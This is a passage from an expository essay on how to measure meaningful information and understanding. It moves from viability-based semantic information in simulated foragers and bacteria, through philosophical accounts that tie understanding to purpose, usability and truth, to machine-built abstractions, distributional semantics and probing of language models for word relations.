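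The agent with the box of food begins with everything it needs to know, but most animals have to find things out as they go. To measure the information they acquire, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, which is how much the present state of the environment reduces uncertainty about the agent's next state when the agent's present state is already known. Scrambling then interferes with the agent's senses but not its initial memory.

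Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried this on a simulated forager. It travels in a straight line, burning fuel, until a piece of food comes within range of its sensor. It then turns towards the food and eats it if it passes close enough. Sowinski and colleagues added noise to the sensor so that the forager turned in a direction that was slightly or badly wrong. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels and used the forager's average lifetime as the measure of viability.

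Up to a certain level, noise made hardly any difference. Beyond it, lifetimes fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues call this level the semantic threshold, and they could derive it from geometry. If the sensor's range is R and the forager can collect food within a distance r, the threshold is

η = (1/π) sin⁻¹(r/R),

where η runs from 0 for a perfect sensor to 1 for one that gives a completely random direction. The information from each sighting is log₂(1/η) bits. For a forager that can sense food twice as far away as it can collect it, r/R is ½ and the threshold is η = 1/6. This forager can be wrong by up to 30 degrees on either side and still collect the food, so it needs about 2.6 bits per sighting. A perfect sensor would supply infinitely many, because an exact direction takes infinitely many digits. The threshold didn't depend on the forager's speed or on how it wandered between meals.

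The 2018 definition has difficulty with this case because it counts bits as meaningless only if losing them leaves viability exactly the same. Even below the threshold, noise makes the forager's path to its food very slightly longer, which shortens its life by a tiny amount. Strictly, then, all the infinitely many bits are meaningful. The measure gives a sensible answer only if someone decides how large a loss of viability to ignore.

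Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, made that decision explicit by ignoring losses of up to 10%. They also thought the forager model was too simple, because it assumes the agent always knows exactly where the nearest food is. Their simulated bacterium lives on a grid of 100 squares and starves after 20 steps without food. At each step it counts the nutrients in and around its square, which gives a number from 0 to 9. If it counts at least one, and no fewer than at the last step, it keeps going in the same direction. Otherwise it moves in a random direction.

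Brand and colleagues then limited how high the bacterium could count. Limits between 4 and 8 barely affected survival, but limits of 3 or less clearly reduced it, except when food was scarcest, where a limit of 3 was enough. Where food is plentiful, a bacterium that can count only to 3 keeps counting 3 and can't tell whether it is getting closer to the source. The amount of meaningful information in the same senses therefore depends on the food supply. Survival rose roughly in proportion to the transfer entropy when food was scarce, but levelled off when there was plenty. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that a bacterium doesn't need to maximise mutual information to survive as well as possible.

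These tests use simulations simple enough for researchers to check the answer, and the measure has worked in them so far, although Sowinski and colleagues had to ignore everything except the nearest food and the forager's response to it. The calculation for all the possible states of a realistic system may be unmanageable. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in models of a living planet and of networks of oscillators, but only propose laboratory experiments with synthetic cells. A related planetary study, *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), omits the scrambling, so it can show how life and climate are correlated but not which correlations life needs.

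Shannon's measure needs no correction in one special case. Bartlett and colleagues describe populations that face changing conditions and can respond to a cue about what is coming. Suppose that wet and dry seasons are equally likely and that each seed grows in only one of them. Without a cue, a plant does best to produce equal numbers of both kinds of seed, and it loses half of them every season. A perfectly reliable cue carries 1 bit and lets the plant produce only the kind that will grow, so the population ends each season twice as large as it would without the cue. All the information about the environment matters here because the seasons differ only in ways that affect the seeds.

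### Goals or survival

The two definitions give different results for the closed airport gate. Missing a holiday is unlikely to affect whether the traveller is alive in a year, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure the announcement carries almost no semantic information. Nor does the padlock's combination, unless the clerk needs something in the shed to survive. Thórisson and colleagues would count both as meaningful, because the traveller and the clerk have goals. Thórisson and Talevi treat staying alive as one important goal among others, except that an agent who fails at it fails at all the rest.

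Kolchinsky and Wolpert prefer survival to goals that an observer assigns. If an economist describes a trader as someone who wants to maximise profits, information about tomorrow's share prices counts as meaningful. But the economist chose that goal, so the information may be meaningful only from the economist's point of view. Survival is supposed to avoid this problem because a living system maintains itself however anyone describes it. Sowinski and colleagues therefore say that viability comes from within the system.

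But Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function. They argue that a viability function should apply to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. That is a good reason to include survival among an agent's purposes but a weak reason to leave out the others, even if survival turns out to be the only purpose that some systems have of their own.

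The scrambling procedure also works with purposes other than survival. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* adapts it to artificial cells that aren't alive and so can't survive or die. These cells detect chemical signals and respond by making a toxin that kills cancer cells, and completing that task replaces survival as the purpose. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines semantic information as the information a system needs either to achieve its goal or to maintain its existence.

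With this change, the procedure can measure meaningful information under the purpose definition. If the clerk's purpose is to open the shed on the first try, scrambling the combination cuts the chance of success from certain to 1 in 10,000, while scrambling the serial number doesn't affect it. The clerk therefore has 13.3 meaningful bits out of 26.6. If the door has two padlocks, remembering the colour of the right one adds another meaningful bit.

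The result then depends on how someone describes the purpose. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that finding a way through a maze can be a special case of finding food, which can be a special case of survival. Whether the texture of the maze's walls is relevant to a rat may depend on which description a researcher uses. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes this choice explicit by counting what an agent's internal model contains about the future conditions that matter to its survival or its goal. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, proposes a more general measure of causal power that applies to both living and non-living systems and doesn't give survival the main role. But information can have large effects without helping anyone do anything, so a measure of causal power alone wouldn't be enough for the definition based on purpose.

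Even when both definitions use the same purpose, Thórisson and colleagues' depends on what the agent works out, while Kolchinsky and Wolpert's depends on what would happen to the agent if it lost the information. A bird's memory of where it hid its food can be meaningful on the second definition even if the bird never deduces anything from it. The second definition avoids the problem of endless deductions, but only for an observer who can compare many scrambled and unscrambled worlds, which the traveller at the gate can't do and so still has to reason about what the information means.

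### Many meaningful bits, little understanding

Suppose the clerk with ten thousand memorised combinations has to open all of those padlocks. At 13.3 bits each, the combinations contain about 133,000 bits, all of them meaningful because losing any would make some padlock harder to open. A locksmith who can open all ten thousand without the combinations needs none of those bits. If understanding were the amount of meaningful information, the clerk would understand padlocks far better than the locksmith.

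Mutual information captures very little of what the locksmith does know. It measures how one thing varies with another, and if all ten thousand padlocks work in the same way, their mechanism doesn't vary, so the locksmith's knowledge of it counts for 0 bits. If padlocks with other mechanisms were included, knowing which mechanism a padlock has would count for a few bits. But whatever all the padlocks still had in common would count for nothing, and general principles are a large part of what the locksmith understands. Similarly, the 2 bits of the agent that remembers where its food is cover the place, but not the fact that eating keeps it alive, because that is the same wherever the food is.

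The amount of semantic information also doesn't depend on whether an agent uses it well. The mutant bacterium that swims away from food has semantic information too, because scrambling that information would change the bacterium's chances of survival, in this case for the better. It could have exactly as many meaningful bits as a healthy bacterium, even though it swims in the wrong direction.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't claim to measure understanding, and they deliberately avoid asking what internal models a system has, if any. Thórisson and colleagues define understanding separately from meaning, by how complete and accurate an agent's models are. But their kind of meaning is still closer to understanding than Kolchinsky and Wolpert's is, because an agent needs models to deduce anything from a closed gate.

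This is a problem for the short form of the purpose definition. A healthy bacterium has meaningful information about food for the purpose of staying alive, so by that definition it understands food. Sánchez Guinea's fuller version also requires the agent to understand the information, which might exclude the bacterium. But then whether an agent understands an object depends mostly on that requirement, which the agent can't meet just by having more bits of information.

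## Does understanding always depend on a purpose?

A healthy bacterium has meaningful information about food but can do little with it except swim. One way to avoid counting this as understanding is to require that an agent can use its information flexibly. *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) builds a definition on this idea. Wilkenfeld later turned to the compression view in *Understanding as Compression*.

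Under the 2013 definition, an agent understands an object if it has a mental representation of the object that it could modify in small ways, and the modified representation would let the agent draw good inferences about the object or act on it effectively. Suppose a padlock won't open even with the right combination. A locksmith who understands the padlock adds rust to a mental picture of the mechanism, works out which part would stick, and oils that part.

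In this definition, context determines which situations the agent must be able to handle and how good the results have to be. Suppose the only thing that ever happens to the shed's padlock is that somebody changes the combination and tells the clerk. The clerk can then replace 4172 with the new number and carry on. The clerk understands the padlock in that context, but not in one where jams also matter.

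The representation doesn't have to be a theory. Kelp illustrates this with an example he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. A heavy weight is tied to a light one. If heavier things fell faster, the light weight would hold the heavy one back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy weight alone. But the pair is also heavier than either weight, so it would fall faster. This is a contradiction, so the rate of fall can't depend on weight. Someone who follows this argument may have no theory of gravity, but they have a picture they can look at in two ways, which is enough on Wilkenfeld's account.

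In one of Wilkenfeld's examples, a pupil scores 4 out of 5 on AP Calculus, a university-level exam for American high-school students. The same knowledge of calculus clearly counts as understanding if somebody is hiring a summer intern, and clearly doesn't if a leading mathematics department is hiring a professor. If the department is choosing students, it is hard to say.

### What purposes might decide

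Purposes evidently affect whether we say the pupil understands calculus, but there could be several reasons for this. Perhaps purposes only determine how much understanding is enough. Height works this way, since a woman can be tall enough to reach a shelf but too short to reach an apple, even though her height is the same.

A stronger claim is that purposes determine how much understanding there is, in the way that a job determines how good a toolbox is. A plumber's toolbox is better than an electrician's for a leaking pipe and worse for a dead socket, although the contents of both stay the same. An even stronger claim is that purposes constitute understanding, so that understanding is nothing more than being equipped to serve them. Similarly, a weed is just a plant that grows where a gardener doesn't want it.

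If a purpose determines only how much understanding is enough, changing the purpose can never change which of two people understands an object better. Whoever understands calculus better when the job is an internship would also understand it better when the job is a professorship. The AP example compares one pupil with three standards, so it supports only the claim that the purpose determines how much understanding is enough.

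Kelp accepts that claim but neither of the stronger ones, because he measures understanding by how complete and well connected someone's knowledge is, whatever anyone wants to do with it. A task only determines how much knowledge is enough for us to say that someone understands. We can say that someone understands calculus if they know enough that they would probably succeed at the task, provided they also had any other skills it required and conditions were favourable.

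The proviso about other skills deals with a case Wilkenfeld had raised. Some dyslexic students understand their course but can't do the tasks universities normally expect of people who understand it, and there may not always be a substitute task they can do. A definition that tied understanding directly to performance would wrongly imply that these students don't understand the course. Under Kelp's definition, they only need to know enough.

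### Usability as the only measure

Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests*, takes nearly the opposite position. To understand something is to be able to use a representation of it to satisfy the interests that matter in the context, and the only measure of how well an agent understands is how usable the representation is for that agent. Usability has three parts:

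- **Manageability** is how easy the representation is to use. An extremely complicated representation may be accurate and still leave a person with limited time and memory unable to solve anything, or likely to make mistakes.
- **Reliability** is how probable success is at one type of task, across situations that might have arisen as well as those that did. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment gets the right time, but has no reliable way of telling it.
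- **Scope** is how many types of task the agent can do. A student who can use logic to spot contradictions and invalid arguments understands it better than one who can only identify tautologies, which are statements that are true whatever the facts.

The clerk scores very well on manageability, since nothing is easier to use than four digits, and badly on scope.

In Søndergaard's main example, your computer breaks down. You call Ned, a technician, instead of Ted, a software developer, and say that Ned understands computers better. The next day your company needs an app, and you recommend Ted, saying that nobody understands computers better. Both remarks sound fine, even though neither man has learned anything in between.

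This reverses the order, so it seems to support the claim that purposes determine how much someone understands. But Kelp could answer that "computers" referred to the machines on the first day and to programming on the second. On this reading, Ned understands one subject better and Ted understands the other, and we can make that comparison without mentioning a purpose.

A better example would keep the object fixed. Suppose one resident of a city knows the metro's lines and connections, while another knows where all the stations are on the ground. The first is more help in planning a journey, and the second when the trains stop and people have to walk. Each knows many things that the other doesn't. To say which of them understands the metro better, Kelp needs some way to decide which missing facts leave a person further from complete knowledge, and he doesn't provide one. Interests are an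 obvious way to decide. Kelp could instead give more weight to facts that explain many others, but it isn't clear that this would help with the metro. The matter isn't settled, but the stronger claim about amounts looks more plausible here than it does for Ted and Ned.

Søndergaard weighs all of our interests and not just the one at hand. If the only purpose that counted on the second day were developing an app, Ned would have no understanding of computers at all, which is plainly wrong. So each context gives some weight to every interest, and the immediate one merely gets more. Søndergaard leaves open how to set the weights, but a simple average with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose Ned succeeds at 90% of repairs and 10% of app-building tasks, and Ted at 20% and 90%:

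| | Score when repairs get 0.9 of the weight and apps 0.1 | Score when repairs get 0.1 and apps 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ned | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Ted | 0.27 | 0.83 |

Ned's score falls a long way on the second day, but not to zero. Weighting also helps with the worry that almost any information about padlocks could serve some purpose, because every purpose counts but most count for very little.

### Whose interests set the standard?

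The retired security consultant is no longer a problem for the purpose definition if the relevant interests can belong to someone else. Wilkenfeld suggests they belong to the person who says the consultant understands padlocks. Søndergaard thinks they belong to whoever judges whether that statement is true, who may be a different person or the same person years later.

One of Søndergaard's reasons is that two people can disagree about understanding without either being wrong. A botanist thinks that the evolutionary history of wheat helps a person understand wheat, while a farmer who wants a good harvest thinks it doesn't. Søndergaard counts intellectual interests as well as practical ones, so both are right relative to their own interests.

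If that is correct, interests affect how much the history adds to someone's understanding, not only whether they understand enough. But the farmer may just mean that the history is no use on a farm. A person who doesn't care about money still gets richer by inheriting some, and the farmer might likewise understand wheat better without caring about its history.

Søndergaard's other reason is that people take back claims to understand. A child knows that coffee is a black liquid from a machine and that his parents get cranky without it, and says he understands coffee. The fact that soft water, with little calcium or bicarbonate, makes coffee taste acidic means nothing to him. Fifteen years later he loves coffee, cares a great deal about the water, and says he never understood coffee. If the child's interests had set the standard for understanding, his claim would have been true and he would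 have no reason to withdraw it.

The coffee drinker may simply have discovered that he was wrong, as people often do about what they understood as children. Søndergaard's explanation also oddly implies that if the man gives up coffee at forty and stops caring how it tastes, he could reverse himself again and say that he understood coffee perfectly well at five. Even if Søndergaard is right about whose interests count, the example requires only a higher standard for understanding, so it supports the claim about what is enough but neither of the stronger claims.

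In *Understanding Attribution*, Morales Carbonell also gives the assessor a role, but requires the assessor to consider what the agent was trying to do. The task can change both which qualities matter and how much of them a person needs. One task may require only accurate judgments, while another may require that they also fit together. Two assessors who apply different standards to the same scientific task can't both be right, because scientists need to converge on an answer. They might both be right about a painting, since people often look for new ways to see an old work, and incompatible ways can be equally good. This view is more believable than letting the assessor's interests decide in every case.

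Morales Carbonell warns that how people use the word "understands" is only indirect evidence of what understanding is, because speakers may reserve the word for understanding that succeeds in some particular way. This warning applies to most of these examples. The cases of Ted, Ned and the coffee drinker could show a lot about when people credit each other with understanding without showing that purposes constitute it.

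### Success for the wrong reasons

If understanding means serving an agent's interests, it needs to matter how the agent serves them. In the Soviet Union, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko promoted a false theory of heredity with the state's support, while the authorities imprisoned and even killed geneticists who followed Darwin. Applying Lysenko's theory was therefore much better for a person's career and safety than applying Darwin's. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers think it would be perverse to conclude that Lysenko's theory gave people more understanding, so they count only scientific goals when judging understanding.

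Søndergaard replies that this restriction is too narrow, because someone can understand the local metro while wanting only to visit their mother across town. He also argues that it doesn't work, using the example of Cindy, an imaginary scientist who believes in fairies. She mixes up her words, picks up a telescope when she wants a microscope, and miscalculates, yet by luck she makes a great discovery every time. Cindy achieves scientific goals, but her fairy theory gives her no understanding of the world.

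In both cases, the success comes from something other than the theory's content, namely politics for Lysenko's followers and luck for Cindy. Lysenko's ideas did not produce the larger harvests he promised. Søndergaard thinks that if they had, we would be much more willing to say they provided understanding.

A student who gets full marks by copying from a neighbour lacks understanding for a similar reason. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski holds that judging understanding means judging performance, and that what is in the person's head doesn't matter. But this student performs perfectly without understanding anything, so Søndergaard requires an internal representation that the agent uses to get the answers. The student is unreliable because they would fail if the neighbour moved to another desk.

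These are good replies, but they limit the claim that purposes constitute understanding. Serving a purpose isn't enough, however important the purpose is. The agent must serve it by using a representation whose content explains the agent's success.

Luck is harder to exclude when it comes at the beginning. Kelp imagines a woman who invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can correct small errors in the story and draw many conclusions from it. If the story is false, Wilkenfeld can reply that the conclusions are no good. But Kelp also supposes that the story happens to be true. She can then reliably answer questions about elephant evolution, just as a clerk who guesses 4172 can open the shed every day from then on.

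Kelp still denies that inventing the story has improved her understanding, and points out that a biology professor who made up such a story should not teach it. Baumberger requires people to be sufficiently committed to a theory before they can understand anything through it. That requirement would exclude her if she regards the story as a game, but perhaps not if she has come to believe it. Her case is a serious problem for the view that purposes constitute understanding, because her story could serve nearly every purpose that knowledge would.

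### Usefulness and truth

Philosophers call understanding factive if it requires truth, as knowledge does. The standard argument that understanding is factive uses cases like Stephen Grimm's refrigerator. You find the refrigerator warm with its light off, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped working. But a short circuit stopped it, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. You don't understand why it stopped, and the natural explanation is that your account is false.

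Another explanation, from Søndergaard, is that accuracy improves understanding only because it improves usability. False beliefs make people less reliable. If you wrongly think the refrigerator stopped because it was unplugged, you will plug it back in and it still won't work. A driver who thinks the car is out of petrol when the battery is flat will fill the tank, and the car still won't start. A more accurate representation usually makes people more reliable at more tasks.

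This explains the refrigerator case well, as long as somebody might want to repair it. But suppose you have already bought a new one and are just curious about what happened to the old one. Søndergaard counts curiosity as an interest, and only the truth will satisfy it. The more interests like this he counts, the closer his view comes to one that values truth for its own sake.

The opposite view, that the quality of understanding depends only on its accuracy, is even harder to defend. Economists learn about markets from models in which everyone is perfectly rational, and biologists learn about evolution in other species from fruit flies, which are convenient to study partly because they are unusual. Some philosophers reply that understanding depends on how many truths a person can extract from a model. Søndergaard answers that a farmer doesn't understand his plants any better for knowing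 what would happen if he soaked them in coffee for three days and sent them into orbit around Mars. Nor do you understand your four-year-old daughter better by working out that her age to the seventh power is 16,384. Something has to separate the truths that matter from the rest, and if interests do this, they help determine how much a person understands.

Engineers' plans are another case in which usefulness seems to come first. Pincock and Poznic (2024), in *Non-Representational Models and Objectual Understanding*, discuss the reaction that turns carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methane and water:

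CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O.

A chemist can use this equation as a description, and would correct it if it had a 3 in place of the 4. An engineer can use it as a plan for making methane. If a technician supplies three units of hydrogen for each unit of carbon dioxide, the engineer corrects the supply and leaves the equation alone. Pincock and Poznic argue that grasping a good plan can give someone understanding of a thing, even though we judge plans by how well they guide production and not by their accuracy. That supports a link between purposes and how much someone understands. It is weaker evidence that truth doesn't matter, because this plan works only if the reaction needs four units of hydrogen.

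These examples are compatible with a view on which truth and usefulness both count. Wilkenfeld (2015) adopts such a view in *MUDdy understanding*, revising the earlier account. On this view, understanding is better when it is more accurate and when the agent can do more with it, and the context decides how much we care about each. A bridge-builder may care mostly about what works, while the writer of a physics textbook may care mostly about what is true. Accuracy remains a merit even when nobody in the context cares about it. But because usefulness also counts, an idealised model can give better understanding than a more accurate one if it is sufficiently easier to use.

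Wilkenfeld's main argument for counting accuracy separately from usability comes from astronomy. When Copernicus proposed that the planets go around the Sun, his predictions were less accurate than those of astronomers who followed Ptolemy and put the Earth at the centre. Sixteenth-century astronomers had little use for either theory beyond prediction. If usability were all that mattered, Ptolemy's followers would have understood better than Copernicus why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, which Wilkenfeld finds hard to accept.

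Søndergaard is inclined to accept it. Copernicus had many unanswered questions, and his theory may have been a temporary setback that proved useful later. For those who disagree, Søndergaard suggests counting a theory's future usefulness, or holding that accuracy generally, though not always, improves usability.

Both suggestions considerably weaken the claim that understanding always depends on a purpose. The Copernican theory was more useful later largely because it was right that the planets go around the Sun, so counting future usefulness is close to counting accuracy. And if we credit Copernicus with better understanding because truth is generally useful, we are crediting him for truth that wasn't useful in this case.

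Søndergaard's remaining argument is that one measure is simpler than two, and so better if it explains the same cases. A single measure also explains why we don't add others, such as beautiful language or psychological comfort. This is reasonable, but usability already has three parts and an unspecified set of weights, so it is only modestly simpler. Wilkenfeld's compromise handles Copernicus more naturally, and it lets purposes affect how good someone's understanding is without fully determining it.

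### Knowing everything and doing nothing

The most direct challenge to the claim that purposes constitute understanding comes from Kelp, who imagines a mind that knows everything there is to know but is completely passive. It can't draw inferences, make predictions or manipulate representations, and it doesn't need to, because it already knows what all the results would be. Kelp thinks that this mind understands everything, and that understanding therefore can't require an ability to do things with what one knows.

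Søndergaard doesn't fully share the intuition, but argues that it would do little harm anyway. Humans can hold only a limited amount of information, so we do better if we can work things out. Wilkenfeld similarly suggests that the mind is as accurate as possible, but that its understanding would be better if it could act on it.

The case may also be incoherent. Kelp's ideal requires well-connected knowledge, so the mind must believe some things on the basis of others. It is not obvious how it could do that without any ability to infer. Hubert and Malfatti argue in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that the highest understanding requires intelligibility as well as sufficient accuracy and truth. If intelligibility includes being able to use what one knows, as it does for Wilkenfeld, the passive mind falls short of the ideal.

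Søndergaard's point about limited agents supports the claim that, for agents like us, what we can do affects how much we understand. It isn't enough to defend the stronger claim that purposes constitute understanding. If even one possible mind could understand things without being able to do anything, then understanding isn't the same as being equipped to serve a purpose.

Wilkenfeld's example of simulated termites shows why. The termites can clear a landscape of wood chips by following simple rules. Each termite wanders at random until it meets a chip. If it is carrying a chip, it drops it, and otherwise it picks up the new one. Then it starts again. Someone can know these rules by heart and have no idea how they clear the ground until they run a simulation and watch the piles form. Kelp's mind wouldn't need the simulation, because it would already know where every chip was at every step.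 A person can't hold all that in mind, so they have to be able to work it out.

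## How could a machine build a system of abstractions?

A programmer who writes a simulation of termites will probably define a class called "Termite", a template from which the program makes many similar items. The programmer takes the class to stand for an insect that carries wood chips, but the computer uses it only to determine how much memory to set aside for each termite and which steps to carry out. Renaming the class throughout the program would not change how the simulation runs.

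Sánchez Guinea argues that a program's classes and labels mean something to its author but are just instructions to the machine. Programs that sort things into groups have the same problem, because people choose the groups, devise the criteria and interpret the results. This describes a program that sorts email into folders better than it describes a neural network, which forms internal categories that nobody chose. But it's still fair to ask what a machine could use to make its own abstractions.

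Sánchez Guinea starts from what any computer can already detect about its own operations, because a machine can't begin with human ideas. A person who sees that a machine has an operation called "print" can immediately think of some things as printable, but the machine would have to understand printing first.

### Describing an operation by its positions

Every operation has a unique number as its identifier, rather than a descriptive name. Most operations also have a composition, which is the set or sequence of smaller operations that make them up. Only the lowest-level operations, such as reading a symbol from a Turing machine's tape, do not. So a machine can tell its operations apart and look up which ones occur inside which others and in what order.

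This is enough for two types of computable concept. One type is occurring within a particular operation. The other is filling a particular position beside given neighbours. Sánchez Guinea illustrates them with two sequences, here called A and B:

A = ⟨φ₁, φ₂⟩

B = ⟨φ₃, φ₁, φ₄⟩

The example doesn't specify what these operations do, so suppose they belong to a robot. φ₁ twists, φ₂ pulls, φ₃ inserts and φ₄ pushes. A then opens a combination padlock, and B opens a door with a key. The operation φ₁ satisfies four concepts:

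| Concept | Condition | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Occurs in A | Helps to open the padlock |
| C₂ | Fills the gap in ⟨_, φ₂⟩ | Comes just before a pull |
| C₃ | Occurs in B | Helps to open the door |
| C₄ | Fills the gap in ⟨φ₃, _, φ₄⟩ | Comes between an insertion and a push |

The abstraction of φ₁ is this list, which Sánchez Guinea writes as φ₁ ⊣ C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄. The right-hand column is for human readers, and the machine has only the other two. But it can make the list without human help and give a reason for each entry by pointing to the sequence. It can also use φ₁ to build new operations when the details of φ₁ are unavailable, much as a programmer can print something on a screen without knowing the steps.

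The lists connect operations to each other. If the robot also has a sequence ⟨φ₅, φ₂⟩, then φ₁ and φ₅ both satisfy C₂, and the machine can treat them as equivalent in that respect. If A is part of a longer operation that fetches a spade from the shed, φ₁ is also linked to fetching the spade. Context limits which links apply. While φ₁ is running inside B, only those through C₃ or C₄ do.

### From lists to a system

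An abstractional machine builds such lists and uses them in its tasks. Whoever defines the machine has to give it a ground, which is material it accepts without further analysis. They also choose the levels at which it works and a rule for breaking things into parts. For a machine that reads English, the ground could be a collection of texts that everyone takes to be meaningful. The levels could be passages, sentences and words, with a rule that splits passages into sentences and sentences into words. A consistency check ensures that new abstractions never contradict those already in the system.

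In Sánchez Guinea's account, the machine's purpose determines which operations it should examine when it describes φ₁. That purpose comes from the machine's set of tasks and isn't part of the abstracting process. A robot whose only task is to open doors would look at B and describe φ₁ by C₃ and C₄ alone.

The purpose therefore comes from outside the machine, which weakens the original complaint. People still choose the tasks, the levels, the rule of decomposition and the texts, but the machine uses the positions it finds to work out which items belong together. This improves on a class called "Termite", but the machine still depends on human criteria.

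Sánchez Guinea also argues that abstractional machines are certain to be feasible, because each is just a special kind of computer program. This means somebody could build one, but not that it would do its tasks well. *Understanding SAT is in P* (2015) later applied related ideas to the logic problem 3-SAT, but the original proposal illustrates them with ordinary language.

### "He is a good man"

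A machine could start with an empty system of abstractions and some texts to learn from. Its task is to find words that can replace a given word in a particular context. It finds the sentences "He is a good man" and "He is a bad man" in the texts. Both "good" and "bad" fill the gap in "He is a ... man", so the machine counts them as equivalent with respect to that concept. If it stopped there, it would offer "bad" as a substitute for "good", which would be grammatical but reverse the meaning.

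To separate the two words, the machine moves up a level and looks at which sentences come next. In one passage, "He is very kind and generous" follows "He is a good man". This gives the machine a new concept, that of coming just before "He is very kind and generous". "He is a good man" satisfies the concept, so that sentence links "good" to it. The machine finds no passage in which the same words follow "He is a bad man", so "bad" has no such link.

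Sánchez Guinea leaves irony out of this example, since a sarcastic writer might well mention the bad man alongside kindness. To include irony, Sánchez Guinea suggests giving the machine a concrete representation of it, then having the machine look for expressions related to both that representation and the sentence. It's hard to see what the machine would find in practice, because sarcastic remarks seldom contain anything that marks them as sarcastic.

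### The company words keep

Linguists had studied words through their positions long before. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of a piece of language as the sum of all its environments. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" have nearly the same distribution. "Lawyer" shares many of their environments, but people rarely use it in "I've had my eyes examined by the same ... for twenty years". Harris concluded that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their distributions tend to differ. He also noticed regularities between neighbouring sentences, and the machine uses these to separate "good" from "bad".

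Textbooks usually mention Harris together with the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, show that the two men had different ideas of what counts as a word's company. Harris meant other pieces of language, while Firth also included the situation in which people speak, with the objects and events around them. Harris himself gave an example where the situation matters. "Bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with somebody from Poland, and you can't tell which from the words alone.

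A machine that only reads text is in Harris's position. Under Sánchez Guinea's definitions, it could move towards Firth's, because a machine can recognise any outside object for which it has a corresponding operation. With a camera and suitable operations, the company that "good man" keeps could include somebody handing over a coat.

Harris's method has an advantage over the machine's lists because it uses frequencies, while the machine records only whether something has occurred. A sentence saying that a lawyer has examined somebody's eyes for twenty years could be true, but Harris looks at how rarely people say it.

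Harris also groups words and parts of words into classes. He thought that listing each element's occurrences was of little interest, because statements about classes are fewer and simpler. Someone who has seen "periodic", "periodicity" and "analytic" can state a pattern that connects the endings "-ic" and "-ity". Unlike a list of occurrences, this pattern allows for "analyticity" before anyone has used the word.

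The machine's concepts refer to particular neighbours, so "He is a good man" and "She is a good doctor" give "good" separate entries, and the description of "good" gets longer with every new sentence. Under Freeborn's test, a machine is memorising if its description keeps growing with the data while the pattern stays the same. The machine could avoid this by treating "man" and "doctor" as members of one class and describing positions by class. It could start from the groups of equivalent items, but the definition of a concept doesn't require it to use classes.

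### The trouble with opposites

Words with opposite meanings are a familiar difficulty for this approach. "Hot" and "cold" both fit "the water is ...", so standard methods represent them as similar, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) gives the example of "formal", for which such methods retrieve both "conventional" and "informal" as related words. One remedy, counter-fitting, pushes opposites apart after the computer has learned its representations. But somebody has to supply a list of opposites first, and Sánchez Guinea wanted to remove that kind of dependence on people.

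The machine would find a difference between almost any two words, so finding one between "good" and "bad" doesn't show that they are opposites. Sánchez Guinea holds that, in general, only an object itself can fill all the same positions as that object. Even Harris's near-perfect synonyms, "oculist" and "eye-doctor", can't be swapped in "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name" without producing nonsense. Measuring the amount of difference, as Harris suggests, helps with "oculist" and "lawyer", but opposites tend to differ in only a few positions.

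Large language models suggest that contexts contain enough information to do better. According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, they can be seen as generalising the distributional idea. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested three of these models on word pairs such as "happy" and "joyful", "happy" and "sad", and "dog" and "animal". They put each pair into bland sentences such as "The word A relates to B", recorded the model's internal activity, and trained a simple classifier to identify the relation from it.

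The overall similarity between the models' representations of two words was a poor guide to how the words were related. But using the most informative layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the classifier identified opposites with 98% accuracy and synonyms with 74%. With the much smaller GPT-2, it achieved 73% and 54%. The information that distinguishes opposites was therefore in particular features of the model's activity.

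This doesn't show that the model has the idea of an opposite. The classifier learned from pairs that people had labelled, and, as Freeborn points out, such classifiers can reveal information that the network itself never uses. Diera and Scherp also altered selected features and found that the classifier's answers changed, but they didn't test whether the model's own sentences would change too.

They found a weakness in how the models relate things at different levels, and the definition of a system requires such relations. These relations have a direction, since a dog is an animal but an animal needn't be a dog. If a model represents this direction properly, swapping the two words should reverse the classifier's answer. With Llama, swapping the words lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 88% to 81% for pairs in one direction, but from 89% to 65% for pairs in the other.

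### What a missing sentence shows

In Sánchez Guinea's example, the machine separates "bad" from "good" because it never finds "He is a bad man" followed by "He is very kind and generous". This is weak evidence unless there was reason to expect the pair. Suppose that "He is very kind and generous" follows one in every thousand uses of "He is a good man", and that the texts contain "He is a bad man" a hundred times. Even if the sentence followed "He is a bad man" just as often, the machine would have about a 90% chance of never finding the pair. The absence would be strong evidence only if the texts contained several thousand uses of "He is a bad man". Similarly, the texts may never describe a left-handed man as very kind and generous in just these words. The machine would then have the same grounds for separating "left-handed" from "good" as it has for "bad".

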